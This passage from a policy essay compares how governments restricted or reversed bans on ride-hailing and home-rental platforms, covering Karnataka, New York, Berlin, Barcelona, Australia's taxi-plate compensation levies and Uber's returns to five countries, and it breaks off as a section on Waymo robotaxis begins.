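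Judges reopened the market instead, when a two-judge bench of the High Court overturned the earlier order on 23 January 2026. The bench ruled that motorcycles could be taxis under national law, and that the state could set conditions but could not refuse a permit just because the vehicle was a motorcycle. It also ruled that a blanket ban unreasonably restricted the constitutional right to trade, according to Bar and Bench's *Karnataka High Court lifts ban on bike taxis*. Brazil's Supreme Court had used a similar argument against Fortaleza's ban.

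Karnataka appealed, citing passengers' safety and poor insurance cover, and the five associations joined in. On 20 November 2026 the Supreme Court dismissed their appeals. Passengers' interests did count in the end with the judges, who did not need their votes. Justice Satish Chandra Sharma said that young women in his office came to work by motorcycle taxi because an auto cost five times as much, as Thyagarajan reports in *Supreme Court allows bike taxis in Karnataka*.

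Karnataka still has some room to resist. On the day of the ruling, its transport minister said he would hold another round of talks before a final decision, and the government was considering strict rules, according to Kannada Prabha, a local newspaper. Delhi and Maharashtra have already set such rules, admitting only electric motorcycles. A similar rule in Karnataka would shut out most of the riders who protested in 2025, unless they could afford an electric motorcycle.

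### When a platform's drivers help it

Tada's 1.7 million users were about 3% of South Korea's population, and Gojek's eight million customers were about 3% of Indonesia's, so the number of riders doesn't by itself explain why the two companies fared differently. The clearest difference was the size of their workforces. Gojek had about 200,000 drivers, while Tada claimed 12,000 jobs. Tada also faced a taxi trade about twenty times larger than its own workforce.

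These are only two cases, and they differed in other ways. A president can quickly reverse a minister's order, whereas Tada had to stop a bill that both main parties supported. Gojek's passengers also had worse alternatives, in a city with terrible traffic and little public transport. Still, people have much more reason to fight for their livelihood than for a convenience. A platform with many drivers therefore has the kind of small, motivated group that Olson expected to win, as well as a large, scattered group of riders.

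A large workforce is not enough if the incumbents are as numerous and better organised, as they were in Bengaluru. Gojek avoided part of this problem by recruiting from the trade it was entering. Ojek drivers had waited for passengers at street corners for years before the app, and those who joined it had little reason to campaign against it. To join a bike-taxi app, an auto driver in Bengaluru would have had to give up his three-wheeler and carry passengers on a motorcycle for a fifth of the fare.

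Drivers' interests can also conflict with the platform's, as they did over minimum pay in New York in 2018. A company that replaces its drivers with software loses their support entirely, and some app drivers already oppose robotaxis.

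## Bans on home rentals: tenants, hotels and hosts

New York State banned most home rentals of under 30 days in 2010, a year before Uber arrived in New York City. Hosts widely defied the rule, according to UCLA Anderson Review, and the city could not enforce it effectively until 2023. Most other governments acted later against Airbnb than against Uber, and only two cities in the European sample had banned Airbnb by 2022.

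Letting one flat to tourists has no noticeable effect on rents. When thousands of owners do this, the effect is hard to separate from other causes of high housing costs. Drapalova and Wegrich call this a "silent transformation", which became a political issue when pressure on house prices grew intense.

Hotels also took time to react. In 2015 New York's hotel association published an estimate that short-term rentals had cut hotel revenue by $2 billion in about a year. The industry then began to mobilise, according to a European Journal of Political Economy study described in the Washington Examiner's *How NYC hotels use regulations to block Airbnb competition*.

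Hotels supported bans to reduce competition, their unions to protect jobs, and tenants and neighbours to return homes to residents. Hosts, many of whom owned property and voted locally, opposed bans and could lose a lot from them. Valentin (2020) estimated that a complete ban in the French Quarter of New Orleans cut property values by 30% in the areas it affected most.

### How New York made an old rule work

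The 2010 rule was hard to enforce because inspectors had to catch hosts one at a time, much as officials in Cracow had to catch Uber's drivers. In 2018 the city council proposed making Airbnb hand over its hosts' names and addresses. Fortune (2018) reported that Airbnb publicised the hotel union's donations to council members and planned television advertisements against some of them. The council passed the rule, but in January 2019 a federal judge blocked it, finding that it probably breached the constitutional protection against unreasonable searches. The city settled for a narrower version in 2020.

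Local Law 18, adopted in January 2022, bars platforms from processing a booking unless the host has registered with the city, according to the New York City Office of Special Enforcement's *Registration Law*. A platform therefore has to check the host's registration in the city's system before it takes any money. The city no longer has to find each illegal rental, because an unregistered host cannot get paid through Airbnb.

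To register, hosts must show that the home is their permanent residence. They must stay there during the visit and can take at most two guests. Rent-regulated homes and public housing do not qualify. Landlords can also put a whole building on a prohibited list, and more than 14,000 owners and managers have done so. The Office of Special Enforcement's *New Report Reveals Number of New Yorkers Registered to Host* gives this figure and lists more than 3,500 approved hosts in mid-2026, three-quarters of whom own their homes.

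The office insists that the law "is not a ban" because it only prevents lets that were already illegal. That is legally correct, and a researcher using the European categories would classify the law as enforcement of existing rules. But a family that wants a flat to itself for a week can no longer legally book one in most buildings.

Few platform bans have worked as quickly or for as long as New York City's, which the city began enforcing on 5 September 2023. The number of short-term rentals fell from about 13,500 in August to under 3,000 in December, according to Travel Weekly's *Airbnb crackdown is a windfall for New York City hotels*. By mid-2026 about 1,600 remained, according to the datastream newsletter's *What did Banning Airbnbs in NYC Accomplish?*

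### Hotels gained more than tenants

Not every short-term listing that disappeared became a home for a tenant. According to datastream, 44% of the banned listings had left Airbnb by January 2024, and 42% had switched to minimum stays of 30 nights, which the law allows. Some of the flats that left Airbnb may have gone to tenants, but others were spare floors in family houses that the owners had never intended to let long-term.

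To estimate the effect on rents, datastream compared areas with many Airbnb flats to areas in the same borough with few, before and after the law, and allowed for new construction. Its best estimate was that the law saved a typical renter $52 a year, with a confidence interval from a saving of $175 to an extra cost of $71. Even the largest saving in that range is less than $15 a month.

This method could miss a benefit that spread evenly across a borough, which is possible because tenants who cannot afford Midtown look elsewhere in Manhattan. It also used asking rents, which may differ from what tenants paid. Still, one would expect a small effect, since the banned flats made up only about 0.6% of the city's rental homes. Santa Monica in California lost about 60% of its whole-home listings in the two years after a similar law, with no detectable effect on rents.

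Airbnb's *NYC sees record rents, hotel rates as short-term rental law continues* cites a 4.1% rise in Manhattan's median rent over the law's first 20 months as evidence that the law failed. This argument is weaker, because rents might have risen faster without the law.

Hotels did better. Boing Boing's *NYC hotels pocket billions after helping push through Airbnb ban* (2025) reports that the law raised room prices by up to $19 a night and earned hotels an extra $2.9 billion in 18 months, citing a study led by Sebastian Anastasi in the European Journal of Political Economy. The two figures are hard to reconcile. New York has roughly 130,000 hotel rooms, so an extra $19 a night would bring in about $1.4 billion even if every room were full for all 18 months.

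The price estimate is more plausible. The average room rate rose from $225 to $290 over the period, according to the Washington Examiner, so the law would account for less than a third of the increase. The city was also renting thousands of hotel rooms as shelters for migrants, which left fewer for visitors. *Hotels benefit from stricter regulations on short-term rentals in European cities* (Falk and Yang, 2021) reached a similar conclusion about who gains.

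### Who won the argument in New York

If hotels were the main winners, Stigler would suspect that they had obtained the law, and Anastasi's team thinks they did obtain it. New York had 1,339 hotels, most affiliated with national brands, and some 22,000 Airbnb listings, many of which were a sideline for their hosts. Olson would expect the hotels to organise more easily. They gave city politicians more than $600,000, while the Airbnb side gave $18,000. The hotel association credits the law to its lobbyists and to a "coordinated push with an affordable housing coalition".

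The researchers also found that hotels outspent Airbnb on lobbying by 20 to 1 in 2023. That spending cannot explain why the council passed the law in 2022, but it may have helped keep the law in place.

In late 2024 three of the hotels' allies, the Crown Heights Tenants Union, Tenants PAC and the immigrant-rights group Make the Road New York, joined the hotel workers' union in a coalition called "Tenants not Tourists", according to Naked Capitalism's *Should the NYC Council Revisit Airbnb Restrictions?* (2024). Homeowners, many of them former hosts, held a rival rally at City Hall to support a bill that would let owners of one- and two-family houses take short-term guests again. They said the income had helped them afford their homes.

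Both sides funded community groups. The hotel workers' union gave $75,000 to Churches United for Fair Housing, while Airbnb spent $150,000 to support RHOAR, a homeowners' group, and $450,000 on another homeowners' organisation, according to Gothamist's *Efforts to revive Airbnb in NYC are sputtering amid multi-million-dollar lobbying efforts*. These payments make it harder to tell how strongly residents felt, though they do not show that any of the groups was insincere.

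The homeowners had a good case. Before the law, the densest cluster of short-term rentals was around Cambria Heights in southeast Queens, not in Midtown, and many hosts there let spare floors to travellers using the nearby airport. In the poorest fifth of postcodes, where 89% of residents were not white, a lost listing cost almost six months of the area's median income, according to datastream, compared with about two months in the richest fifth.

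The bill's opponents replied that it would help investors too. In *Homes, Not Hotels*, a report from an anti-poverty group, Stein, Mironova and colleagues (2025) argued that letting owners rent out a house without living there during the stay would raise the price of small houses, so fewer families could buy one. One- and two-family houses make up more than 28% of the city's homes, according to the hotel workers' union (Hotel and Gaming Trades Council, *Airbnb-backed bills fail in City Council*, 2025).

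The union reports that Airbnb spent millions of dollars on the 2025 city elections. The bill to ease the restrictions still died that December without a vote (Bloomberg Government's *Airbnb’s NYC Comeback Dashed After Bill Easing Restrictions Dies* (2025)), so the hotels' earlier advantage in donations cannot fully explain its failure. About two-thirds of New York households rent, and a politician who sided with Airbnb risked looking indifferent to rents, whether or not the law had lowered them.

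The city has refused every request since. In March 2026 Airbnb asked it to suspend the law for two months during the football World Cup, and council leaders said they would not consider it. On 30 November, Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, proposed letting hosts rent out their main homes if their leases allow it. City Hall answered that homes should be for New Yorkers, according to EconoTimes' *NYC Keeps Short-Term-Rental Rules as Chesky Seeks Primary-Home Rentals* (2026). By then, some hotel rooms were listed at more than $1,000 a night, according to Chu's *Mamdani's admin shuts down Airbnb CEO's comeback push* (2026).

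Few of the visitors paying these prices could vote in New York, so Airbnb had no equivalent of the riders who defended Uber there in 2015.

### Berlin separates residents from investors

Berlin passed a law against the misuse of housing in November 2013. Its restrictions applied from May 2014, but existing holiday flats had two years to comply. From May 2016, anyone letting a whole flat to tourists needed a permit, which the city's districts rarely granted. Those who let without one could be fined up to €100,000. Residents could still rent out a room if they kept at least half the flat for themselves.

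Duso and colleagues (2020) found that Berlin's restrictions greatly reduced Airbnb listings. They used that reduction to estimate how much short-term rentals had raised rents, and found that the effect depended on the type of flat and the number of holiday lets nearby. Berlin's tenants may therefore have gained more than New York's.

The law was hardest to defend when it applied to people's own homes. Stopping a family from letting their flat while they are away on holiday does not free it for a tenant, because the family is coming back. Owners of second homes made a similar argument, and in August 2016 Berlin's administrative court ruled that the districts had to give several of them permits.

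Berlin relaxed the rule from May 2018. Residents could get a permit to let their main home while they were away, with no fixed limit on days, and owners could let a second home for up to 90 days a year. The city also introduced registration numbers and raised the maximum fine to €500,000. Hosts who lived in Berlin got most of what they wanted, but investors with several holiday flats still had to close them. Airbnb therefore had fewer sympathetic hosts to present as victims of the law.

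Chesky's 2026 proposal for New York resembles the Berlin compromise. New York's refusal may reflect how hard it is to verify that a host lives in the home. According to the New York City Office of Special Enforcement, 74% of the applicants the city rejected for failing to correct their applications had not proved that they were the permanent occupant.

### Japan, Mexico City and Cape Town

Japan's national government wanted more rooms for foreign visitors before the 2020 Olympics. Letting a home by the night generally required a hotel licence, which few Airbnb hosts had. A law that took effect on 15 June 2018 allowed people to let their homes after registering, but for no more than 180 days a year. Hotels and traditional inns had pressed for the limit, and neighbours had complained of noise and rubbish. Local governments could restrict lets further, and Kyoto limited them in its residential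 districts to about 60 days in winter.

Two weeks before a law meant to legalise home rentals took effect in Japan, the country's tourism agency told platforms to cancel bookings with hosts who had not registered. Airbnb removed about four-fifths of its Japanese listings within days. The law therefore acted at first as a ban on most home rentals, although the number of registered homes later grew.

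Mexico City set a similar limit in October 2024, when its congress voted to bar hosts from letting a home for more than half the nights in a year. The city government wanted to keep homes for residents of central districts such as Roma and Condesa, where foreign remote workers had pushed up demand. Hotels also wanted tighter rules for their competitors, while Airbnb and its hosts opposed the cap. Protests against rising rents in July 2025 showed that many residents thought the city had not done enough.

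Both limits aim at homes that owners let to tourists all year. If an owner can let a flat to tourists on only half the nights, a permanent tenant may bring in more money. But a city can enforce a limit on nights only if it knows how many nights each home was occupied. The platform has that information, which neighbours can only guess at.

Cape Town has restricted home rentals less. It is one of Airbnb's largest markets in Africa, and housing campaigners blame tourist flats for making central districts unaffordable to people who work there. Hotels and guest houses have complained that they face costs that home rentals avoid. But tourism is a major employer, property owners are influential, and the city has generally allowed short lets in homes. In 2025 it was considering charging business property rates on homes let full-time to tourists, a milder step than a cap.

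### Why European law treats Airbnb differently from Uber

An association of French tourism businesses tried to use an old licensing law against Airbnb, much as taxi associations had done against Uber. It complained that Airbnb was acting as an estate agent without the required licence. In December 2019 the European Court of Justice ruled that Airbnb was an online service, and that France could not enforce the licensing requirement against it because France had never notified the European Commission of the rule.

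The court had treated Uber as a transport company because Uber created the service it sold and controlled its main terms. Airbnb did not set the rents, and hosts could find guests through estate agents, classified advertisements or other websites, as they had long before Airbnb existed. Airbnb's search and payment tools were therefore a separate service from the accommodation.

An online service based in one EU country can generally operate in the others under its home country's rules. Airbnb's European company is in Ireland, so a city elsewhere in the EU could not simply require it to obtain a local licence, the way London required Uber to. The city could still regulate the hosts, because a flat in Paris is subject to French housing law whoever advertises it.

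Paris had for years capped lets at 120 days a year and taken Airbnb to court for displaying homes without registration numbers, as *Imposing Regulation on Advanced Algorithms* (2020) recounts. Owners facing large fines argued that the French rules broke EU law, and several of the city's cases paused while the European court considered the argument.

In September 2020 the court sided with the city, holding that a shortage of long-term rental housing can justify requiring owners to get a permit before they repeatedly let a home for short stays. The permit had to be proportionate, and France's applied only in large cities and areas where housing was scarce. The court accepted that later inspections would come too late, because the home would already have left the long-term rental market. In 2021 a Paris court fined Airbnb about €8 million for listings without registration numbers.

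Three years after the permit ruling, the same court ruled that Barcelona could not limit hire cars to protect taxi incomes. Restricting home rentals to protect hotels' incomes would presumably be rejected for the same reason, but a city can restrict them to protect its housing, and hotels still benefit. Allying with tenants therefore gives hotels a justification for restrictions that judges accept, as well as more votes.

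### Barcelona lets its licences run out

Barcelona stopped issuing most new tourist-flat licences years ago. In June 2024 its mayor, Jaume Collboni, announced that the city would end the existing ones too. He relied on a Catalan decree of November 2023 that gave tourist flats in areas short of housing five more years, after which owners need a new planning licence. Barcelona has decided not to grant any of these licences. The flats must therefore close after 9 November 2028, according to El Folio's *Barcelona prevé eliminar sus 10.600 pisos turísticos en 2028* (2026).

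Spain's conservative People's Party challenged the decree, and the Constitutional Court rejected its appeal in March 2025. Collboni welcomed the decision, according to Catalan News' *Barcelona mayor welcomes Constitutional Court ruling on tourist apartment restrictions* (2025). Owners had already sought €4.28 billion in compensation from the Catalan government, but the court held, with two judges dissenting, that the decree did not expropriate them (Ara's *Constitutional Court hits multi-million-dollar claims for the closure of tourist apartments* (2025)).

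The plan has not closed any of these flats yet. The city had 10,101 licences when Collboni announced the plan and 10,627 in October 2026. The decree allows exceptional extensions of up to five years, so some flats could stay open until 2033. Tourist-flat companies, owners and opposition parties object to the plan. Barcelona elects a new council in May 2027, 18 months before the deadline, and a new majority could rewrite the planning rules before then.

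Meanwhile, the city is trying to make the flats less profitable. In October 2026 it provisionally approved a property tax surcharge of up to 150% on them and hoped to confirm it in December, according to Catalan News' *Barcelona provisionally approves property tax hike of up to 150%* (2026).

European law could still obstruct Barcelona's plan to eliminate tourist flats. In September 2026 the European Commission presented a housing proposal that both sides say supports them. The owners' association, Apartur, argues that the proposal sets very demanding conditions for restricting short-term rentals, according to idealista/news' *Apartur afirma que la norma europea "cuestiona" eliminar pisos turísticos en Barcelona* (2026). Tot Barcelona's *Collboni es reafirma en què eliminarà els pisos turístics* (2026) reports that Collboni says the proposal endorses his plan. The 2020 ruling accepted permits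 as a way to protect housing, but Barcelona plans to refuse every permit, which goes beyond that.

The effect on rents is also uncertain. Tourist flats are about 1% of Barcelona's homes, nearly twice the share that New York's law removed from its rental stock. But after the ban, owners could sell their flats, live in them or leave them empty instead of letting them to residents. New York's experience suggests that many will look for a form of letting that remains legal.

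### Finding the hosts

Outsiders can see a platform's listings but usually not the exact address, the host's full name or the number of nights booked. *Identification of the Breach of Short-term Rental Regulations* (2022) showed how to find Irish listings that might break the rules using only public Airbnb data. Inspectors can use this to decide where to look, but they still need to find the flat and check for a permit. At the time, eleven Irish counties had taken no action against such hosts.

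EU rules that apply from 20 May 2026 give authorities much of the missing information. Where a city, region or country registers hosts, each home gets a number that the platform must display. Platforms must randomly check these numbers and, in most cases, report every month how many nights each home was let and to how many guests. Authorities can order platforms to remove listings without a valid number. The rules do not cap rentals or require any government to do so, but they allow authorities to enforce a cap without inspecting every home.

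National politics can still interfere with the European rules. Spain set up a national registry to meet them, but its Supreme Court annulled the registry in May 2026 after a challenge from the region of Valencia. According to Spain in English (2026), the court held that the central government could not impose a registry on top of those the regions already ran. Opponents had also objected that owners had to register the same home twice. The European Commission had told Spain to end this duplication by 20 May, according to the estate agent Alegria Real Estate's *Spanish Supreme Court annuls unified short-term rental registry*.

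Barcelona will need reliable data even more after 2028, when thousands of owners lose the right to let their already furnished flats to tourists. *Barcelona Sees 47% Rise in Illegal Tourist Flats* (Serra, 2026) reports city figures showing that the number of unlicensed tourist flats rose by 47% between May and August 2026. Summer demand or better detection could explain some of that increase. Platforms can report only the bookings they handle, so the city will still need inspectors to catch owners who find guests through social media or private agents.

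## What incumbents lost, who was compensated and how banned platforms returned

Barcelona intends to close more than 10,000 tourist flats without compensating their owners. Owners of taxi licences had a similar grievance when governments let platforms in. Many had paid a high price for a licence because the state limited the supply, and the state then let thousands of competitors work without one. A few governments compensated them. Others banned the platforms and later let them back on terms that suited taxi firms. Neither policy was designed for drivers who leased their cabs.

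### How much drivers' pay fell

Berger, Chen and Frey (2018) estimated in *Drivers of disruption* that taxi drivers' earnings fell by about 10% after Uber arrived in an American city. Uber reached cities at different times, so they could compare changes in pay in cities it had entered with changes in cities it had not. They found no significant change in how much taxi drivers worked. Comparing taxi drivers with bus and lorry drivers, whom Uber did not affect, supported the result.

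Their data came from a census survey that puts taxi drivers and Uber drivers in the same occupation. An earlier version of the paper, *Drivers of Disruption* (Berger, Chen and Frey, 2017), covered the 50 largest metropolitan areas from 2009 to 2015 and found that hourly earnings fell by up to 10% among waged drivers but rose by up to 10% among the self-employed. Many of the self-employed were probably new Uber drivers, so the rise is little evidence of what happened to existing taxi drivers.

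In *Driving the Gig Economy*, Abraham, Haltiwanger and colleagues (2024) object that Berger and colleagues' estimates either mix in new Uber drivers or, when limited to employees, leave out most of the taxi trade. In 2010 the industry had about 42,000 wage-earning drivers and 163,000 self-employed ones. To avoid both problems, Abraham and colleagues used tax records to follow self-employed people who were already driving in 2009 and 2010.

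The losses they found were smaller and depended on whether the city limited the number of taxis. Four years after Uber arrived in cities without a limit, drivers who had earned at least $12,000 in 2010 were making about $1,200 a year less than they otherwise would have, a loss of almost 7%. Lower earners made about $600 less, and more of them gave up driving. In cities with a limit, the lower earners who kept driving lost nothing, and the higher earners lost about a third as much as in cities without one. In New York both groups earned slightly more.

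Drivers in the most protected cities did not lose the most. This may be because licence owners absorbed the loss, as they had to charge less for leases once drivers could switch to Uber. Abraham and colleagues did not test this explanation, and other differences between the cities may also have mattered.

The study's figures may understate the harm for two reasons. Drivers in cities without a limit seem to have driven about 80 more miles a week after Uber arrived, a rough estimate based on the expenses they claimed. The study also measured income, so it leaves out what owner-drivers lost when the price of their licences fell.

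Evidence from other countries is mixed. *A note on the impact of Uber on Brazilian taxi drivers' earnings* followed individual drivers through a labour survey and found no significant change in hourly earnings, but only over the first six months or so. It also summarises Chang (2017), which found that taxi drivers' revenue in Taiwan was about 12% lower in Uber's first year and 18% lower in its third. If drivers' costs stayed the same, their income would have fallen by a larger percentage than their revenue.

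The Brazilian result is consistent with Uber having taken many customers from taxis. *Evaluating the Competition Effects of Uber's Entry* (Resende and Lima, 2018) found that rides booked through Brazilian taxi apps fell by an average of 56.8% in cities where Uber operated. Only some taxi passengers used those apps, and people who hailed a cab in the street may have been slower to switch.

In July 2018 Finland abolished its limits on taxi licences and its national maximum fare, except in the island region of Åland. Jääskeläinen, Leppälä and Väättänen (2023) compared the rest of the country with Åland in *Effects of Taxi Market Deregulation*. They found that drivers' income fell by about 5% in small regions and 10% in medium-sized ones, but did not change significantly in the largest. But Uber and its rivals operated only in the largest regions, where many new firms entered and passengers paid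 about 28% less.

Competition from apps therefore cannot explain the losses in the Finnish countryside. A more likely cause is that the government began to put publicly funded trips, such as journeys to hospital, out to tender. These trips brought in about 40% of the industry's revenue, and a larger share in rural areas. But the comparison rests on a single small region, which may differ from the mainland in ways the researchers could not observe.

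All these studies measure what happened when a platform arrived or the rules loosened, so they are only indirect evidence of a ban's effect. They suggest that a ban would have saved a typical driver between nothing and a tenth of his income in most places, and somewhat more in Taiwan.

### The price of a New York medallion

Licence owners had far more to lose. The average price of a New York medallion peaked at $1.32 million in 2014, according to Chauffeur Driven's *Rising Medallions Could Be Good News for All NYC Transportation*. Medallions sold for between $325,000 and $750,000 in 2016, and one sold for $241,000 in March 2017, according to CBS News' *How much is a NYC taxi medallion worth these days?*. The $250,000 often given as the 2016 price was what one seller was asking in October of that year, as Faber (2016) reported in *Uber and Lyft are demolishing New York City taxi drivers*.

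The average medallion price reached its low of $79,106 in May 2021. The head of the city's taxi commission told the council that medallions were selling for $90,000 to $200,000 in early 2025 (hearing transcript, citymeetings.nyc, *Current medallion values and TLC's role in the market*, 2025). The top of that range is 85% below the peak.

Uber caused only part of the fall. Lenders had let buyers borrow on very loose terms while prices were rising, which pushed prices higher still, and the pandemic later sharply reduced the number of passengers. The city's 2018 cap on app cars left the existing ones on the road and did not bring the price back. It could protect their drivers from new competitors, but it could not make the right to run a taxi scarce again.

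Gothamist reported that the city estimated fleets owned about half of the 13,587 medallions. Owner-drivers who had borrowed to buy a medallion when prices were near their peak were in the worst position, because they still owed the money after it had lost most of its value. Eight taxi drivers took their own lives in 2018, and many of them had cited heavy debts.

New York's first relief scheme, announced in March 2021, set aside $65 million and offered owners of up to five medallions a grant of $20,000 each. Drivers protested that this was far too little for people who owed several hundred thousand dollars. The city later agreed new terms with the largest lender and the drivers' union (City of New York, 2022). The city paid $30,000 towards each loan, the lender cut the rest to at most $170,000, and a public reserve fund guaranteed the remaining debt.

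By 17 January 2023, lenders had forgiven $356 million on 1,789 medallions (New York City Mayor's Office, *Mayor Adams, TLC, Senator Schumer Celebrates $350 Million in Debt Relief*, 2023), or about $199,000 per medallion. The city's grants on those medallions would total only $54 million. Lenders had good reason to accept the write-downs, since a guaranteed $170,000 loan may be worth more than a $500,000 loan that might not be repaid and is secured on a licence that would sell for much less.

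The scheme cancelled debt but did not compensate owners for their medallions' lost value. An owner who had paid off his medallion before the crash got nothing. Those who took part still owed up to $170,000, more than the average medallion's sale price of $137,330 in May 2022. But their monthly payments fell from an average of $2,200 to at most $1,234, which mattered more to people who intended to keep driving.

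Yellow cabs have only partly recovered. In 2025 they made 57% as many trips as in 2019 (Hines, 2026, *Testimony of Acting Commissioner Evan Hines*). Full-time yellow-cab drivers took in about $60 an hour before expenses, almost the same as full-time drivers for Uber and Lyft. But a typical medallion owner was still paying around $25,000 a year on loans for the car and the medallion.

### Australia charges the passengers

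New South Wales, the state that contains Sydney, legalised ride-hailing in December 2015 and promised the taxi industry A$250 million. In 2018 it began funding this with a levy of A$1 on every taxi and ride-hailing trip. The levy had raised more than A$259 million by June 2022, the Newcastle Herald reported.

The first payment was A$20,000 per licence, or "plate". According to Startup Daily, a plate had been worth A$367,000 in 2014 and sold for around A$70,000 after ride-hailing arrived, so the payment covered about 7% of the drop. In September 2022 the government offered another A$100,000 for each Sydney plate. 2GB's *Passenger levy raised to fund taxi plate compensation* reports that the industry rejected this offer, and two months later the government raised it to A$150,000. A state election was then four months away, which may have influenced the increase.

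The better offer raised the cost of the whole scheme from A$645 million to A$905 million, according to The New Daily (2022). To pay for it, the government raised the levy to A$1.20 and extended it to 2030. The sums work out roughly as follows, if the total includes what the state had already collected and we ignore the cost of running the scheme:

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Still to raise after June 2022 | A$905m − A$259m | A$646m |
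| Trips needed | A$646m ÷ A$1.20 | 538 million |
| Trips needed each year for eight years | 538m ÷ 8 | 67 million |
| Trips needed to pay for one Sydney plate | A$150,000 ÷ A$1.20 | 125,000 |

A taxi that makes 6,000 trips a year would need more than 20 years to raise A$150,000 from its own passengers. The scheme can pay sooner because Uber's passengers contribute too. Between 2018 and mid-2022 people in the state took somewhat under 60 million trips a year, even with the pandemic years included, so 67 million was a realistic target.

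Victoria paid large owners less than they would have received in Sydney. It gave A$100,000 for a first licence and A$50,000 each for up to three more, with a further A$50 million for owners in serious hardship, according to the Premier of Victoria's *Supporting The Industry And Providing Better Services*. An owner with four licences therefore received A$250,000. In Sydney, where the limit was six plates, the 2022 offer alone would have given the same owner A$600,000.

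Victoria first planned a levy of A$2 a trip but settled on about A$1. Its whole package cost A$500 million and has now been paid, according to the Victorian Government's *Reforming commercial passenger services*. At A$1 a trip, the levy would cover that cost after about 500 million trips. The same reform abolished annual licence fees of up to A$23,000, which made it much cheaper to start running a taxi.

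These levies tend to last. New South Wales had introduced its levy for a maximum of five years. Victoria's levy, now A$1.25, rises with consumer prices and also funds services for disabled people, according to State Revenue Office Victoria's *Commercial passenger vehicle service levy*. South Australia doubled its levy to A$2 in July 2025, according to its Department for Infrastructure and Transport's *P2P Industry Update #94*. Uber called the New South Wales levy a tax on consumers and promised to keep lobbying for an end date. But few passengers will campaign against a charge of about a dollar, as Stigler would have expected.

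Compensation per plate matched losses only crudely. An investor who bought a Sydney plate for A$70,000 just before the pandemic more than doubled his money. A driver who had borrowed A$400,000 for one still lost most of that money, and a driver who had leased a taxi for 20 years without owning a plate had no claim.

Drivers did share in a later settlement. Taxi and hire-car owners and drivers in four states sued Uber, arguing that it had knowingly launched an illegal service and taken their income. In March 2024, just before the trial, Uber agreed to pay A$271.8 million. That averages about A$34,000 for each of the more than 8,000 claimants, before legal costs and the litigation funder's share. Unlike the levy, this money came from the company, but it took about a decade to arrive, and Uber was well established by then.

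Mexico City's levy helped taxi owners less directly than the Australian one. Rules issued in July 2015 legalised ride-hailing and required the companies to pay 1.5% of each fare into a fund for general improvements for taxis, transport and pedestrians. No taxi owner could claim a particular amount from the fund, whereas the Australian levy, which would be 5% of a A$20 fare, gave each licence owner a fixed sum.

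### Five returns

In Colombia, Uber came back within weeks by rewriting its contract with passengers. The five countries below required more of it.

| Country | How the earlier service ended | How it returned |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | A court banned UberPop in March 2015 | With licensed drivers from 2016; a new transport law took effect in August 2021 |
| Taiwan | Uber suspended its service in February 2017, facing fines of up to NT$25 million | With rental-car firms in April 2017, then as app-booked taxis from late 2019 |
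| Hungary | Uber left in July 2016, after a new law let the state block its app | With the Budapest taxi company Főtaxi in June 2024 |
| Denmark | Uber left in April 2017, ahead of a new taxi law | With the Copenhagen taxi company Drivr in early 2025 |
| Japan | The transport ministry stopped Uber's trial of private cars in Fukuoka in 2015 | Under taxi companies' management from April 2024 |

Hungary's taxi drivers kept nearly everything that Uber had threatened. Uber returned to Budapest after eight years, but all its trips there now go to licensed taxis, and it cannot undercut other taxis because the city sets a single fare. The app brings the taxi firm Főtaxi extra bookings, especially from tourists who already have Uber on their phones. Taxi firms still had a digital rival during Uber's absence, because Bolt, an Estonian platform, was sending passengers to licensed Budapest taxis.

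Denmark's 2017 taxi law kept the trade's standards but ended the cap on licences, so new taxi firms could enter even before Uber returned. Uber now works with licensed taxis that meet the law's equipment rules. The unions largely got what they had campaigned for, but owners who had hoped to keep licences scarce did not.

German taxis kept the exclusive right to pick up passengers in the street and wait at ranks. The 2021 law also kept the rule that hire cars must return to base between bookings, though Uber had already found ways around it in Berlin. The law let cities set minimum fares for hire cars, and Essen has since done so. But it set no general limit on the number of hire cars, and Uber's can still take most pre-booked trips in cities that don't set minimum fares.

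Taiwan's taxi trade needed two attempts to end unlicensed competition from Uber. After the first, Uber returned with cars and drivers from rental firms. It still offered something very like a taxi ride without a taxi licence, and taxi drivers protested again. In 2019 the transport ministry made rental cars with drivers charge by the hour or day, which ruled out ordinary short trips. Uber then moved its drivers into an existing category of taxis that passengers book by app and that need not be yellow. These drivers need a professional licence and may not charge less than ordinary taxis. Thousands of the previously unlicensed drivers continued to compete with the taxi trade, now with licences.

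Japan's taxi companies conceded the least. The country had lost about a fifth of its taxi drivers during the pandemic, and passengers were complaining of long waits. The government therefore allowed people without a professional licence to carry passengers in their own cars, but only in areas and at hours when taxis were short. A taxi company must recruit and train these drivers and is responsible for their safety. Passengers book through apps such as Uber and pay the same fare as for a taxi. The platforms have no say over who may drive, when or at what price.

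### Was the ban worth it?

Taxi firms in all five countries got better terms than those in most large American cities, where Uber kept its unlicensed drivers and owners received no payment for their licences. The main benefit came from enforcing the licence requirement, and other places got some of the same terms by doing so without a ban. New York required licensed drivers and cars from the start. Sweden got rid of unlicensed drivers by prosecuting them for running illegal taxis, while Uber's licensed service carried on.

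Partnerships with taxi companies may owe even less to the bans. Uber has listed New York's yellow cabs in its app since 2022, even though it never left the city. In its early years, it expected to replace taxis and had investors willing to pay for the attempt. By the 2020s, it was short of drivers and under pressure to make a profit, so sending passengers to existing taxis became attractive. Uber might not have offered Budapest's taxi firms the 2024 deal in 2014, whatever terms they would have accepted.

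Waiting did help in that sense, because the platform that came back was easier to live with than the one that had left. Taxi firms also had several years to build their own apps. But an owner who wanted to retire then would have cared more about the price of his licence, and a ban that courts or a new government might lift does little to protect that price. Sydney's owners received A$170,000 per plate from the two payments, which is less than half the 2014 price but does not depend on keeping Uber out.

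Drivers without a licence of their own had the opposite interest. Compensation per licence gave them nothing, while fixed fares and a limit on competitors protected their daily takings. Even Japan's scheme, which heavily favours taxi companies, disadvantages drivers. They find passengers most easily when taxis are scarce, and they now share those hours with part-timers whom their own employers may have recruited.

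## Driverless taxis: New York, Minneapolis and cities abroad

Taxi drivers who lost passengers to Uber could switch to driving for Uber, but a robotaxi company has no such job to offer them. The largest robotaxi company in the United States is Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet. In June 2026 it was providing more than 500,000 paid rides a week in ten American cities, according to *New York City has defeated Waymo* (Popa, 2026). That is about 71,000 a day, or a quarter of Uber's daily total in New York in July 2017. Waymo hoped to reach a million rides a week by the end of 2026, and its fleet had grown from 700 cars in early 2025 to about 4,000 by September, according to *Minneapolis is pushing for drivers to sit behind the wheel of Waymos* (Rogelberg, 2026).

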